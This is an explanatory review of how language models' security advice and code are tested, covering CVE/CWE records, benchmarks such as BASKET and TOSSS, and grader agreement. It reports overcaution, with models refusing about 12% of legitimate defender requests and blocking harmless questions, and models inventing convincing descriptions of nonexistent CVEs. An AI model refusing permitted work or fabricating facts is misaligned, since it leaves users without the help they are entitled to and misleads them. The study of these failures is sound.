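# How reliable language models are as a source of software security guidance, and how this is tested

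## What security guidance is and what makes it reliable

Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text and source code and generate both on request. Software developers use them through chatbots such as ChatGPT and coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot and Codex, and many of their requests involve security. A developer may ask directly how to store passwords or whether a newly announced flaw affects a product. Often, though, developers ask for code without mentioning security, and the code they get may be vulnerable to attack. All of these answers are security guidance because developers act on them. No single test can establish how far to trust them, because a model can state a security rule correctly and then write a program that breaks it.

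### Weaknesses, vulnerabilities and who keeps the records

Security specialists distinguish a type of mistake from a flaw in a particular product. The *CWE Glossary* from MITRE, a US non-profit, defines a weakness as a condition that could, in some circumstances, contribute to introducing vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a flaw that results from a weakness and that someone can exploit to do harm. MITRE numbers the weaknesses in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which has over 900 entries according to *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026). For instance, CWE-89 is SQL injection, in which a program builds a database query in the language SQL in a way that lets a user's input change what the query does.

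Individual vulnerabilities go on a separate list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). CVE-2026-41640, for example, is an SQL injection (CWE-89) vulnerability in NocoBase, a platform for building applications without writing code. *AuraForge* (2026) reports that two NocoBase features inserted values from stored records directly into the text of a query, and that the fix passes those values to the database separately. A model may explain SQL injection correctly, since textbooks have covered it for many years, and still have no information about CVE-2026-41640, which got its number in 2026.

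A CVE number alone is of little use to a developer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), whose staff add severity scores and lists of affected products. Until recently, they aimed to do this for every entry. But NIST (2026) reported that submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Staff completed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but could not clear the backlog. Since April 15, 2026, they have prioritized entries that meet certain criteria. The rest still appear in the database, but NIST has set no date for adding their details. The reference record for a real vulnerability may therefore lack these details, which is a problem both when a model looks up the vulnerability and when a researcher needs an answer key.

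Developers usually need the advisory, which is the published notice of a vulnerability. GitHub, the code-hosting service, keeps a large database of advisories. A typical advisory lists the affected versions, the first fixed version and a severity level from low to critical, and sometimes a workaround for people who cannot upgrade yet. Remediation means anything that removes a vulnerability or limits its harm, such as an upgrade, a code change or a setting. GitHub's staff check some advisories for validity and completeness. GitHub imports others automatically from the NVD and publishes them unchecked.

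The main rule books for writing secure software are those of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which concentrates on web applications, and the CERT coding standards, which include detailed rules for C and C++. OWASP also publishes the OWASP Top 10, a well-known ranking of web application risks. *SoK*, a survey of research on secure code generation by Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), calls the individual rules secure coding principles. Examples include "use parameterized queries" and "avoid weak cryptographic primitives". The survey collects 456 such rules, 218 from OWASP and 238 from CERT.

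Patir and colleagues point out that the principle of validating input guards against many weaknesses, while a single weakness such as command injection (where user input reaches the operating system's command line) may call for several principles. Assigning the right CWE number to a piece of code therefore doesn't show that a model can pick the right defence.

### The forms guidance takes

The simplest form of security guidance is a written answer to a developer's security question. It might explain what SQL injection is, why it is dangerous, and how to prevent it.

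It is harder to get a model to warn about a vulnerability that the user didn't ask about. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (Sajadi, Le and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 on 300 questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow whose code contained a vulnerability. In one example, a developer wanted to remove stray characters that a script was adding to web addresses. The script also switched off the check on a website's security certificate, which lets an attacker intercept the traffic. All three models fixed the stray characters, but none mentioned the certificate. Across the study's datasets, the models flagged the vulnerability in only 12.6% to 40% of cases. Those models are several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the example still shows that an answer can solve the problem the user asked about and leave out the most important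 one.

Security guidance also includes facts about published vulnerabilities, such as which versions CVE-2026-41640 affects. Questions about these facts have a right answer, which is usually in an advisory. A recommended fix tells a developer what to do, and it can be sound in general but useless in a particular case. For example, "Upgrade to the latest version" doesn't help a team whose other software only runs with the old one.

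Finished code is also security guidance, although it looks the least like advice. Whoever accepts the code also accepts the security decisions in it, usually without noticing them. The *GenAI Code Security Report*, a 2025 test of over 100 models, gives the example of a database query and concludes that the model chooses whether to build it safely, since the developer doesn't have to specify this.

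### One rule, two answers

Suppose a developer asks a model how to query a database safely, and the model recommends parameterized queries. That is the first option in OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* too. The difference between following the advice and ignoring it comes to a few characters:

```python
# Unsafe: the user's text becomes part of the query
db.execute("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")

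# Safe: the query stays fixed and the text travels separately
db.execute("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

In the unsafe version, the database receives one string and cannot distinguish the programmer's text from the user's. A quotation mark in the name ends the quoted text early, and the database treats whatever follows as part of the query. An attacker can use this to change the condition, for instance to one that is true of every user. In the safe version, the database receives the complete query before the name. It then compares the whole name, including any quotation marks, with the names on file and finds no match.

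Now suppose the developer starts a new conversation and asks only for a login function. Both ways of building the query fit the request and behave the same for ordinary names. A functional test, which checks that a program does its task, might try the right password once and a wrong one once, and both versions would pass. A security test submits a name crafted to alter the query and checks that the login fails. The unsafe version does not pass this test because it lets the attacker log in.

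An examiner can correctly mark a model's security advice as right while a tester correctly fails the program it writes, because the examiner compares a sentence with an answer key and the tester runs code. Patir and colleagues call the difference between these two kinds of score the knowledge-actuation gap. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) used 119 tasks built on the same principle as the login request. Each task gives the model the opening of a function and a comment on what it should do, with no mention of security. Each also comes with two reference solutions written in advance, one that passes only the functional test and one that also passes the security test. Every task is therefore designed so that a program can work and still be insecure.

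Patir and colleagues list several possible reasons why a model writes unsafe code even when it can state the rule against it. The model may fail to connect the rule with the task, apply only half of the defence, or put the check in the wrong place. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) provides some evidence for the first explanation. Recent leading models produced safe code 21.8% of the time on average when the prompt contained only the task. A general request for secure code raised this to 84.3%, and naming the specific weakness to avoid raised it to 95.4%. The general request did not explain how to make code secure, so the models must already have had most of the knowledge they needed.

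Current models mostly get the login example right. In *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked five assistant set-ups, including Codex and two versions of GitHub Copilot, to build a small website with a login page and hand-written SQL. The prompt didn't mention security. All five used parameterized queries, but none locked an account after repeated failed logins, so an attacker could keep guessing passwords. In *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns*, Rashidi (2026) compared smaller samples of code from openly downloadable models with Stack Overflow answers to the same database tasks. The query was parameterized in 88% of the models' code, compared with 50% of the human answers. Rashidi's program only searched the code for telltale patterns, a crude form of static analysis (looking for insecure patterns in source code without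 running it), but the difference is large.

SQL injection is also unusually easy to avoid. The *GenAI Code Security Report* notes that a parameterized query is the right choice wherever the values come from, so the model doesn't need to know about the rest of the application. To avoid other weaknesses, it has to work out which values an outsider can control. Even with SQL, the danger can be harder to see than in a login form. In NocoBase, the hostile text was in the keys of records already in the database, which a programmer could easily have mistaken for trusted data.

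### What reliable can mean

Security guidance must be correct, and how researchers check this depends on its form. For general knowledge, they set exam questions with fixed answers. Patir and colleagues turned their 456 rules into 6,382 questions covering what a rule states, why breaking it does harm, how to apply it and when it is relevant. Researchers check facts about a vulnerability against the advisory, and they test code for both security and functionality. A high score on one of these checks is evidence of how a model would do on the others only if someone has shown that the results are related.

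Correct guidance, such as "use parameterized queries", can still be too incomplete to act on. OWASP notes that placeholders cannot stand for table names, column names or the sort order. A developer who wants to let visitors sort a list by any column will find that the rule doesn't work there, and may well go back to pasting text into the query. The remedy is to have the program choose from a fixed list of permitted names. The short rule would probably count as a correct answer on an exam. Catching the omission takes an expert who checks the whole answer against a list of what it should contain. Sajadi and colleagues graded warnings in roughly this way, recording whether each one covered the cause of the flaw, how an attacker could exploit it and how to fix it. Singh and colleagues graded code similarly, using a checklist of security controls and giving half marks for partial ones.

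Guidance also goes out of date, in a language model's case because the model learns from text collected only up to a certain point, its knowledge cutoff. It has learned little or nothing about anything later, such as a vulnerability announced the following month. Older practice, on the other hand, may be over-represented in the text. A guide to instructing coding assistants by the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, quotes the French and German cybersecurity agencies as saying that outdated programs in the training data lead models to suggest outdated protection for passwords, such as the long-discredited method MD5 (OpenSSF, 2025). Graders can test for missing facts by asking about vulnerabilities from after the cutoff. To detect outdated practice, they have to check answers and code against the current edition of the rules.

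The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software searches for relevant documents, such as a security advisory, and gives them to the model with the request so that it need not answer from memory. Retrieval works for principles as well as news, and some systems fetch secure coding rules or examples of safe code. But the documents may be poor. For example, an NVD entry that no one has completed won't list the affected products. The model may also fail to use the documents it receives, and Patir and colleagues warn that these methods don't guarantee that a model given the right principle will apply it. A test of a model with retrieval therefore also tests the search and the database, and its score doesn't carry over to the same model working from memory.

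Reliable guidance must also be consistent. Two developers with the same problem will phrase it differently, and a model may give different answers even to the same wording. A test that asks each question once, in one wording, can't measure this, so researchers have to reword or repeat the questions. Santos de Moura and colleagues had each model write every program 100 times, which distinguishes a model that is always safe on a task from one that is safe two times in three. Repetition doesn't show the effect of rewording, however. The *GenAI Code Security Report* cites earlier findings that small changes in wording can produce very different responses, and its testers wrote five versions of each type of task partly for variety.

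The last requirement is openness about uncertainty, which matters most to people who can't check the answer themselves. To test it, researchers can ask the model how confident it is and compare that with how often it is right, or include questions it can't answer, such as one about a CVE number that doesn't exist. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) reports that Kharma and colleagues found models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were often overconfident about the security of the code they wrote. A test that only runs the code and records whether an attack succeeded can't detect this overconfidence, because any assurance that the code was safe would be in the text around it.

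## Exam questions and answers graded by experts

The easiest way to test what a model knows about security is to give it a multiple-choice exam. The model replies with a letter, and a program checks it against the answer key. Nobody has to read an explanation or run code, so testers can ask thousands of questions. With four options, a model that only guesses gets about 25% of the questions right.

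### Multiple-choice exams

Language models wrote many of the questions in the older exams. For *CyberMetric* (2024), GPT-3.5 turned standards, books and research papers into questions with four options each. The exam comes in four sizes, from 80 questions to 10,000. Experts spent over 200 hours checking it, but it is less clear how many of the questions they covered. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025), which describes a model specialized in security, uses only the 500-question version because the larger ones had no additional human validation. Thirty people took the 80-question version without notes. The best of the 25 models tested scored higher than they did, though very experienced experts scored higher than the small models.

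SecEval has more than 2,000 questions in nine areas, including web security and cryptography. GPT-4 wrote them from textbooks, official documentation and standards, according to *RedSage* (2026). SecQA, from 2023, is much smaller, with 242 questions according to *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues, 2025). With that many questions, a score of 90% has a margin of error of almost four points either way, so the exam can't separate two good models.

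No single exam has replaced these, and *RedSage*, which introduces another security model, still includes CyberMetric and SecEval among its benchmarks. But newer tests go beyond multiple-choice questions about facts. *SecBench* (2024) added 3,087 short-answer questions, on which the models differed more than on multiple choice because they had to produce the answer themselves. OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest, with 89.24 out of 100. The questions by Patir and colleagues, described earlier, have fixed answers but test more than definitions.

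Exam scores can differ even when the answer key is fixed. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity exams, attributes part of a score to the software that administers the test. For instance, SecEval's questions can follow a few worked examples, while another exam opens with a statement that the model is a cybersecurity expert. Two published scores on the same exam are therefore comparable only if the testers used the same set-up.

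Some testers also ask each question several times and report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is right. If a model gives n answers to a question and c of them are right, the estimate for that question is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Suppose a model answers a question eight times and is right four times. Its pass@1 is 0.5, but its pass@3 is 0.93 and its pass@5 is 1, since any five of the eight answers must include a right one. Pass@1 is the relevant figure for advice, because a developer usually reads one answer and wouldn't know which of five to believe.

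### Choosing the safer of two functions

*TOSSS* (Damie, Ertan and colleagues, 2026) also uses fixed answers, but its questions consist of real code. Each question shows a model two versions of a function, from before and after programmers repaired it in response to a publicly disclosed vulnerability. The versions appear in random order, and the model can answer only A or B. The repaired version is the right choice, so no expert had to write an answer key. In one pair, from the networking program MiniUPnP, an attacker could crash the program because the old function could follow a pointer with no valid address (CVE-2019-12111).

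The score is the share of pairs in which the model picks the repaired function, so random guessing would score about 0.5. Damie and colleagues tested 14 models on 500 pairs in C or C++ and 500 in Java, and the scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.89. Mistral Large 2512 scored lowest, no better than chance. GLM-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 led on C and C++ with 0.858 to 0.878, which is too close to rank them on 500 pairs. Scores clearly improved within the Claude family, from 0.752 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.864 for Claude Opus 4.6. Codestral 2508 and Qwen3 Coder Next, two models built for coding, were among the bottom four.

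Those rankings come from a prompt that asked only which version the model preferred. A second prompt asked for the most secure version. It raised the average by just 2 points for C and C++ and 3 for Java, and Codestral got worse. The effect is surprisingly small, given how much a general request for secure code helped the leading models in the study described earlier. The tasks and models differ, but a likely explanation is that a reminder helps a model apply its security knowledge when writing ordinary code, while many of these pairs involve a flaw that the model can't detect even when asked for the most secure version.

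Damie and colleagues argue that a model which can't recognize the secure version is unlikely to write one. That is plausible for subtle flaws, but a model could avoid common ones without being good at comparisons, for example by using parameterized queries because most of the code it learned from does. A model could also get a high score simply by choosing the more cautious-looking function, since many repairs add a check.

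### Grading explanations and designs

An exam with longer answers needs someone to grade them. Siddiq and colleagues built one called BASKET, which arranges 1,172 tasks by Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme teachers use to sort learning goals from recalling facts to creating something new. The six levels are:

- **Remember:** 266 multiple-choice questions, 142 from online courses and 124 from quiz websites.
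- **Understand:** explaining ideas from an introductory security course, and naming the vulnerability in a short Python program.
- **Apply:** answering practical questions from the course, and explaining how an attacker could exploit the program.
- **Analyze:** working through short scenarios, and fixing the program and justifying the change.
- **Evaluate:** writing a report on the threats to each of 26 small web applications.
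- **Create:** completing five projects from a graduate course, in 12 parts.

The five models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and small versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, all well behind today's best. Siddiq and colleagues reworded the multiple-choice questions so that a model couldn't answer them from memorized originals alone. If a question had several right answers, the model had to select all of them and no others. The team tested every model except GPT-5-mini at two settings of temperature, which controls how random the answers are.

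People graded the explanations from 1 to 5 using a written description of each score. An answer got 1 if its fix failed to remove the vulnerability or broke the program, and 3 if the fix worked but the explanation was superficial. To get 5, an answer had to give the best available fix and explain why it was better than the alternatives.

The table shows the results on a scale from 0 to 100. For the second, third and fourth levels, it includes only the course questions, with a mark of 1 converted to 0 and a mark of 5 to 100. The ranges cover both temperatures and, at the first level, both sets of questions.

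| Model | Remember | Understand | Apply | Analyze | Evaluate | Create |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84–88 | 88 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 87 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70–89 | 91–92 | 92–95 | 82–84 | 81 | 78–86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83–89 | 85–87 | 87–88 | 80–88 | 69–87 | 72–89 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 79–81 | 83–90 | 82–85 | 88 | 67–68 | 57–61 |
| Llama 3.1 | 71–77 | 88–92 | 73–75 | 75–82 | 47–49 | 55–62 |

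Siddiq and colleagues conclude that performance "degrades significantly" at the higher levels, but their figures support this only for two small models, Llama and Qwen. GPT-5-mini scored 92.82 out of 100 on the threat reports, more than on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers also calculate each model's "knowledge boundary", the highest level up to which it always meets a chosen minimum score. GPT-5-mini's boundary is the top level even with the strictest threshold, 0.8. With that threshold, GPT-4o-mini at the higher temperature has no boundary, because it fails at the early levels.

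Even for those two, the drop could partly come from the tests. Each level has its own tasks and grading scheme, and nothing guarantees that 80 points on one are worth 80 on another. The threat reports also earned marks for presentation. GPT-4o-mini got about 28 of 30 marks for identifying threats but only about 2 of 10 for the overview, which is close to the minimum. Siddiq and colleagues capped the length of every model's answers except GPT-5-mini's, and a long report suffers most from a cap. Gemini's reports scored 68.61 at the low temperature and 87.38 at the high one. A single setting thus made a bigger difference than the choice between several of the models. (Gemini's lowest project score is doubtful too, because it includes a total of 1 for a project whose two parts are listed as 0 and 6.)

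On the Python programs, GPT-5-mini's answers averaged 4.90 out of 5 when the model was told that a program contained a vulnerability and asked to identify it. The average fell to 4.08 when the model was asked whether there was a vulnerability at all, which is the question developers usually have.

### How far graders agree

Before dividing up the work, two of BASKET's graders independently marked the same samples, 237 answers to the course questions and 365 about the Python programs. They agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.41 on the first and 0.42 on the second. Kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by luck:

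$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the share of answers on which the graders agreed, and p<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each grader uses each mark. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For example, if two graders would agree by chance on half of the answers, a kappa of 0.41 means that they agreed on about 70%.

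A senior researcher settled the disagreements, and the graders then divided the answers among themselves, so most marks are one person's judgement on a scale that two people had read differently. Averaging over 100 programs largely cancels random errors, but it doesn't remove the bias that arises if a strict grader marked more of one model's answers than another's. Differences of a few tenths of a point, such as Gemini's 4.49 against GPT-4o-mini's 4.62 on understanding, are therefore too small to rank models by. The gap between 93 and 48 on the threat reports is far too large for moderate disagreement to explain, although Siddiq and colleagues give no kappa for that level.

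### Recurring misconceptions

The most useful result for developers may be the list of 51 recurring misconceptions that Siddiq and colleagues compiled from answers scoring 60% or less. Some are invented, such as an attack called "Distributed XSS". Others would be dangerous because they sound reasonable. For example, some answers recommended HTTPS, the encrypted connection between browser and website, as protection against cross-site scripting. But in that attack, the website itself sends the attacker's script as part of the page, so encrypting the connection doesn't block it.

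Another misconception concerns websites that let a user open someone else's record by changing a number in the request. Models proposed accepting only POST requests, the kind a browser sends when someone submits a form, but an attacker can send a POST request with a changed number just as easily. To fix the flaw, the website has to check whether the user is allowed to see the record.

The list of misconceptions also shows that graders can be wrong, or at least too strict. It includes the belief that division by zero is a security vulnerability, yet MITRE's weakness list has an entry for it, CWE-369, because it can crash a program. How much the crash matters depends on whether an attacker can trigger it and what it would interrupt.

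### Warnings nobody asked for

All of these exams make clear that the subject is security, or at least ask the model to compare code. The 300 Stack Overflow questions that Sajadi and colleagues used, described earlier, didn't mention security. For half of them, someone on the site had pointed out the vulnerability in a reply. For the other half, nobody had, and the researchers also changed the code's appearance, for instance by renaming variables, to make a model less likely to recognize it from training.

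Three of the researchers read all 900 answers. On the first group, GPT-4 warned about the vulnerability in 40% of cases, Llama 3 in 28% and Claude 3 in 22%. On the second, the rates were about 17%, 13% and 12%. Sajadi and colleagues suggest that the models relied on what they had seen in training. That may be right, but no human reader had noticed the flaws in the second group, so those flaws may simply have been harder to notice.

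The models were best at spotting exposed secrets. They warned about sensitive information written to log files in 31% of cases and about passwords stored in the code in 30%, but about code that could let an attacker exhaust a server's resources in only 11%. When they warned, they generally explained more than people on Stack Overflow did. Llama 3 and GPT-4 gave the cause in 95% of their warnings on the first group, compared with 82% for the human replies.

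Sajadi and colleagues then took 50 questions on which none of the three models had warned of the vulnerability, added the words "Address security vulnerabilities", and gave them to GPT-4 again. It warned on 19 of the 25 questions from the first group but only 6 of the 25 from the second. The reminder thus worked mainly where the flaw was familiar or easy to see. Adding the findings of CodeQL, a static analysis program, raised the figures to 24 and 20. In four of the 50 answers, however, the model addressed the vulnerability but did not answer the developer's question.

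### Questions from ordinary users

Prakash, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of LLM Responses to End-user Security Questions*, studied advice for people who aren't developers. They collected questions from the help pages of banks, government agencies, security companies and similar organizations, and compared the models' answers with what such organizations recommend. Four graders practised over three rounds until their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two people, reached between 0.63 and 0.76. This was clearly higher than the agreement among BASKET's graders, though the four had only two or three marks to choose from.

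The study covers 1,244 answers, but its percentages come from the 900 that GPT-4 gave. Of these, 73% were fully accurate and 68% were thorough, but only 415 (46%) were accurate, thorough, relevant and direct. About 1% were completely wrong, so the typical bad answer was mostly right but contained an error or omission. Prakash and colleagues looked at Llama 3 and Gemini only on questions where GPT-4 had done badly, to see whether they made the same kinds of mistake. The 344 answers from those two models therefore can't be used to estimate how often they are wrong.

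GPT-4 did worst on how-to questions, giving thorough answers 57% of the time, compared with 72% for factual questions. Across the three models, the most common problem was wrong or missing steps for a particular product, such as an instruction to use a menu item that no longer existed in the Safari browser. If a question named a product, platform or company, the chance of a fully accurate, thorough and relevant answer fell from 60% to 44%.

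Several errors would matter to developers too. All three models recommended changing passwords regularly and mixing different kinds of characters, which NIST had stopped recommending years before. A developer who followed this advice would build outdated rules into a login page. The models also sometimes treated HTTPS as a sign that a website is legitimate, although more than half of the links in phishing emails already used it in 2019. BASKET's graders found the same overreliance on HTTPS a year after this study, with different models and questions.

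These models are now old, and some of their mistakes have probably disappeared. More recent work uses questions that real users typed. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) found that a third of these questions asked for general knowledge and about 12% for help with protecting something. Almost 7% asked for help with an attack, which a set of questions from help pages would not include.

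### Refusals of legitimate questions

A model can also fail a defender by refusing to answer. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorized competition in which participants defended computer systems, so every request was legitimate. The models refused 291 of them, or 12.2%. The refusal rate was 19.5% for a safety-focused model, 10.2% for a leading general model and 6.6% for an openly available one.

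The models refused 30.5% of requests containing terms such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", but only 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. Defenders can hardly avoid these words. A developer testing a repair, for instance, may need to know how the exploit works. Refusals are probably less common for everyday programming questions, which seldom involve an attack in progress, but they are most common for people who need help urgently.

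Harmless questions can also trigger refusals. Prakash and colleagues found that Gemini's default settings blocked "Can a password be attacked by brute force?" and a question about scanning a computer with a well-known antivirus program. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) trace such problems to rules that ban whole topics. They propose weighing what an answer would contribute to an attack against its value for defence, and considering how often legitimate users ask for it. This approach would judge a request by its technical content and give less weight to its vocabulary or the user's stated purpose.

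### Rewording and repetition

Prakash and colleagues tested whether rewording a question changes the advice a model gives, using 42 rewordings of 10 questions. They compared each answer with the answer to the original question and judged 3 of GPT-4's 42 answers, 4 of Llama 3's and 7 of Gemini's not similar enough, or one in nine overall (14 of 126). When they repeated seven questions five times in the same words, only one set of answers, from GPT-4, varied too much.

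The researchers concluded that the models were consistent enough for them to ask each question once. That is reasonable for a study of averages, but a one in nine chance that another wording would have produced substantially different advice is quite high for an individual developer. Ten questions are also very few, and they came from help pages, where the wording is clear and contains no mistaken assumptions. A worried developer's question may be unclear and rest on a mistaken assumption.

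Checking consistency is slow because someone has to compare every pair of answers. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* automates this with a checklist of what an answer should contain. For each item, a second model finds the passages that cover it in two answers to the same question and checks whether they support each other. *Automated Consistency Analysis of LLMs* (2025) uses 40 job interview questions. Most ask for well-known facts, but seven describe a situation, such as a suspicious email from a bank, and leave more room for good answers to differ. Neither approach measures whether the advice is right, since a model may repeat the same outdated password rule every time.

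### Models as graders

Prakash and colleagues needed six months to grade 900 answers from GPT-4. Because expert grading is so slow, many researchers now give the job to another model. Damie and colleagues consider this problematic, because the aim is to find out whether models can be trusted on security.

A language model seems to grade security answers more reliably when it has reference documents. For *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025), thirty experts wrote 115 open-ended questions, and OpenAI's o3 decided which of two answers to each was better. Without reference documents, it agreed with human experts in 80% of cases, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. With documents that experts had selected, agreement rose to over 90%, which removed at least half of the disagreements.

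Model graders did similarly well in other tests that gave them evidence. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a model decided whether a reported flaw matched a known vulnerability. It agreed with two human annotators on 48 of 50 cases, and in the other two it rejected a match that they had accepted. In *SecRespond* (2026), a test of how well AI agents clean up after a break-in, three models and a security expert graded the work using the same marking scheme. The models' agreement with the expert reached a kappa of 0.94, which isn't directly comparable with BASKET's 0.41 because this version of kappa gives partial credit when two marks are close.

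In both cases, the model compared an answer with a standard that someone had already worked out, which is much easier than judging unfamiliar security advice. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), which tested 37 models with five sets of grading instructions, accordingly recommends model graders for basic assessments of quality and security and calls for more research on complex ones. A grader without reference material may well make the same mistake as the model it is grading, such as giving full marks to an answer that says HTTPS stops cross-site scripting.

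### Leaked questions, high scores and untested advice

Exam scores are hard to interpret once the questions are public, because a model may have seen them in training. Siddiq and colleagues reworded their multiple-choice questions for this reason, but they accept that similar ones circulate widely online and may have inflated the results. TOSSS has a similar problem because its repaired functions come from open-source projects, where anyone can find both the vulnerable and repaired versions, and often a description of the flaw. Damie and colleagues can add new vulnerabilities automatically, which would help if testers used only those published after a model's knowledge cutoff, but the 500 pairs in each language came from an existing public collection.

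High scores are also hard to compare, because once the best models get around 90%, a few faulty questions can account for much of the difference between them. According to *RedSage*, SECURE's creators checked the questions in their exam, which is built partly from CWE and CVE records, by hand and removed or corrected the flawed ones. Not every exam has been checked this way, and a model that answers a faulty question correctly will lose marks. Consistent with these high scores, Patir and colleagues find that knowledge of secure coding is "broadly present" in current systems. They regard low scores as a bad sign for the code a model will write, but don't take high scores as proof that the code will be secure.

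These tests also do not establish that the advice works. Prakash and colleagues only compared answers with official recommendations. BASKET came closest to a practical check by asking models to repair vulnerable Python programs. The programs came from a collection that includes tests and an environment for running them, but BASKET's graders marked the repairs by reading them. A repair could therefore get 5 out of 5 without anyone trying to attack the repaired program.

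## Questions about particular vulnerabilities and recent incidents

A grader can usually check an answer about a particular vulnerability against the advisory, which takes less judgement than BASKET's graders needed. But the answer is harder for a model to recall than a general rule, because only a handful of web pages may mention a minor vulnerability. The right answer can also change within days, while a definition rarely changes that quickly.

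### Real and invented CVE numbers

*Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations* (Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ChatGPT can describe a vulnerability from its CVE number. The researchers took 100 real CVE numbers at random from GitHub's advisory database and used a program to make up 100 more in the same format, discarding any that the NVD listed. They asked ChatGPT to fill in a form for each number, giving a title, the affected product and versions, the severity, the CWE number, the publication date and a description.

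ChatGPT wrote equally convincing descriptions of vulnerabilities that don't exist. An evaluator found 96 of the 100 descriptions for real vulnerability numbers believable, and 97 of those for invented numbers. But 95 of the descriptions for real numbers had nothing to do with the ones in GitHub's records, and the other five matched only in part. When the researchers asked directly whether the invented numbers were real, ChatGPT didn't identify any as fake.

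The results were very different when Abdullah and colleagues reversed the task. They gave ChatGPT the text of the 100 real advisories and asked for the CVE numbers, and it got 94 right. One explanation is that a CVE number contains very little information about the vulnerability. CVE-2016-3722, for example, has only a year and four digits unrelated to the product. Its advisory mentions the program Jenkins, two version numbers and an unusual way to stop someone logging in by editing a "full name". Any of these details could help a model recall the CVE number that usually appears beside them.

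ChatGPT may also have simply copied the CVE numbers. The records taken from GitHub start with a line that gives the number, and the paper doesn't say whether the researchers removed it. In a further test, ChatGPT received its own texts about the real vulnerabilities, written on a form with no line for the number, and gave the original number for only 1 of the 100. This result doesn't settle whether it had copied the numbers or remembered them, because most of those texts described something else. The 94% is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT remembered the vulnerabilities.

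The figures for believable texts also need careful interpretation. The paper calls these texts "reliable", meaning only that someone might believe them, and one person made all the judgements. A text could fail if its publication year differed from the year in the CVE number. By that rule, GitHub's own record of CVE-2016-3722 would fail, because GitHub published it in 2022. The instructions also required ChatGPT to return only the completed form, which left little room to express doubt.

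The researchers ran the tests between April and June 2024. They don't name the version of ChatGPT or say whether it could search the web, so their percentages can't be applied to current models. But the tests show that a believable advisory is no evidence of a real vulnerability, because a developer who judged these texts by how they read would have trusted nearly all of them.

### Separating memory from lookup

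A model can answer a question about a vulnerability from memory or from a document it has been given. Researchers can distinguish the two by comparing its answers about vulnerabilities disclosed before and after its knowledge cutoff. If the model correctly describes a later one, it almost certainly used a document. An earlier one may have been in its training data, and the same problem affects coding tasks built from past vulnerabilities. Researchers can also change the document and see whether the answer changes with it.

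Fayyazi, Zuzak and Yang (2025), in *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)*, combined the two methods. They chose 500 serious vulnerabilities, 50 from each year from 2016 to 2025, and asked three openly available models, Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Small 24B and Llama 3.2 3B, how an attacker could exploit each one, giving only its CVE number. They list cutoffs of August 2024 for Gemma and October 2023 for Mistral.

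Each question came either alone or with one of three documents: the correct NVD description, a general definition of a CVE, or the description of a different vulnerability. The table shows what Gemma wrote about CVE-2024-5756, an SQL injection vulnerability in a WordPress newsletter plugin.

| Document supplied | Gemma's account of CVE-2024-5756 |
|---|---|
| None | A flaw in VMware ESXi, which runs virtual machines |
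| General definition of a CVE | The same ESXi flaw, with advice to disable or remove a service called OpenSLP |
| Description of another vulnerability | A missing check in a different WordPress plugin, Digital Publications |
| Correct NVD description | SQL injection in the newsletter plugin, up to version 5.7.23 |

The second answer is probably the most dangerous for a developer because it recommends a specific remedy. Someone who followed it would change a VMware server and leave the website vulnerable.

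Nobody graded the answers to all 500 questions. Fayyazi and colleagues instead calculated how much of each answer came from the document. A model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called a vector. For every token in the answer, their program checks whether its vector adds anything new to those of the question, meaning that no combination of those vectors can produce it. The program then repeats the check with the document included. The share of the answer credited to the document is

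$$A^{\text{rag}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\left[\delta_i = 1 \text{ and } \delta'_i = 0\right]$$

Here L is the number of tokens in the answer. The value δ<sub>i</sub> is 1 if token i is new compared with the question alone, and δ′<sub>i</sub> is 1 if it is new compared with the question and document together. The vectors come from the model's first layer, before the surrounding text has influenced them, so the score is close to the share of the answer's words that appear in the document but not in the question.

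The models scored about the same with the wrong description as with the right one, for both old and new vulnerabilities. Fayyazi and colleagues conclude that models don't recognize individual CVE numbers and assume that the document is about the right vulnerability. The example in the table supports this, but the scores alone can't prove it. A model that replied "this text describes a flaw in the Digital Publications plugin, which is a different vulnerability" would also repeat many of the document's words.

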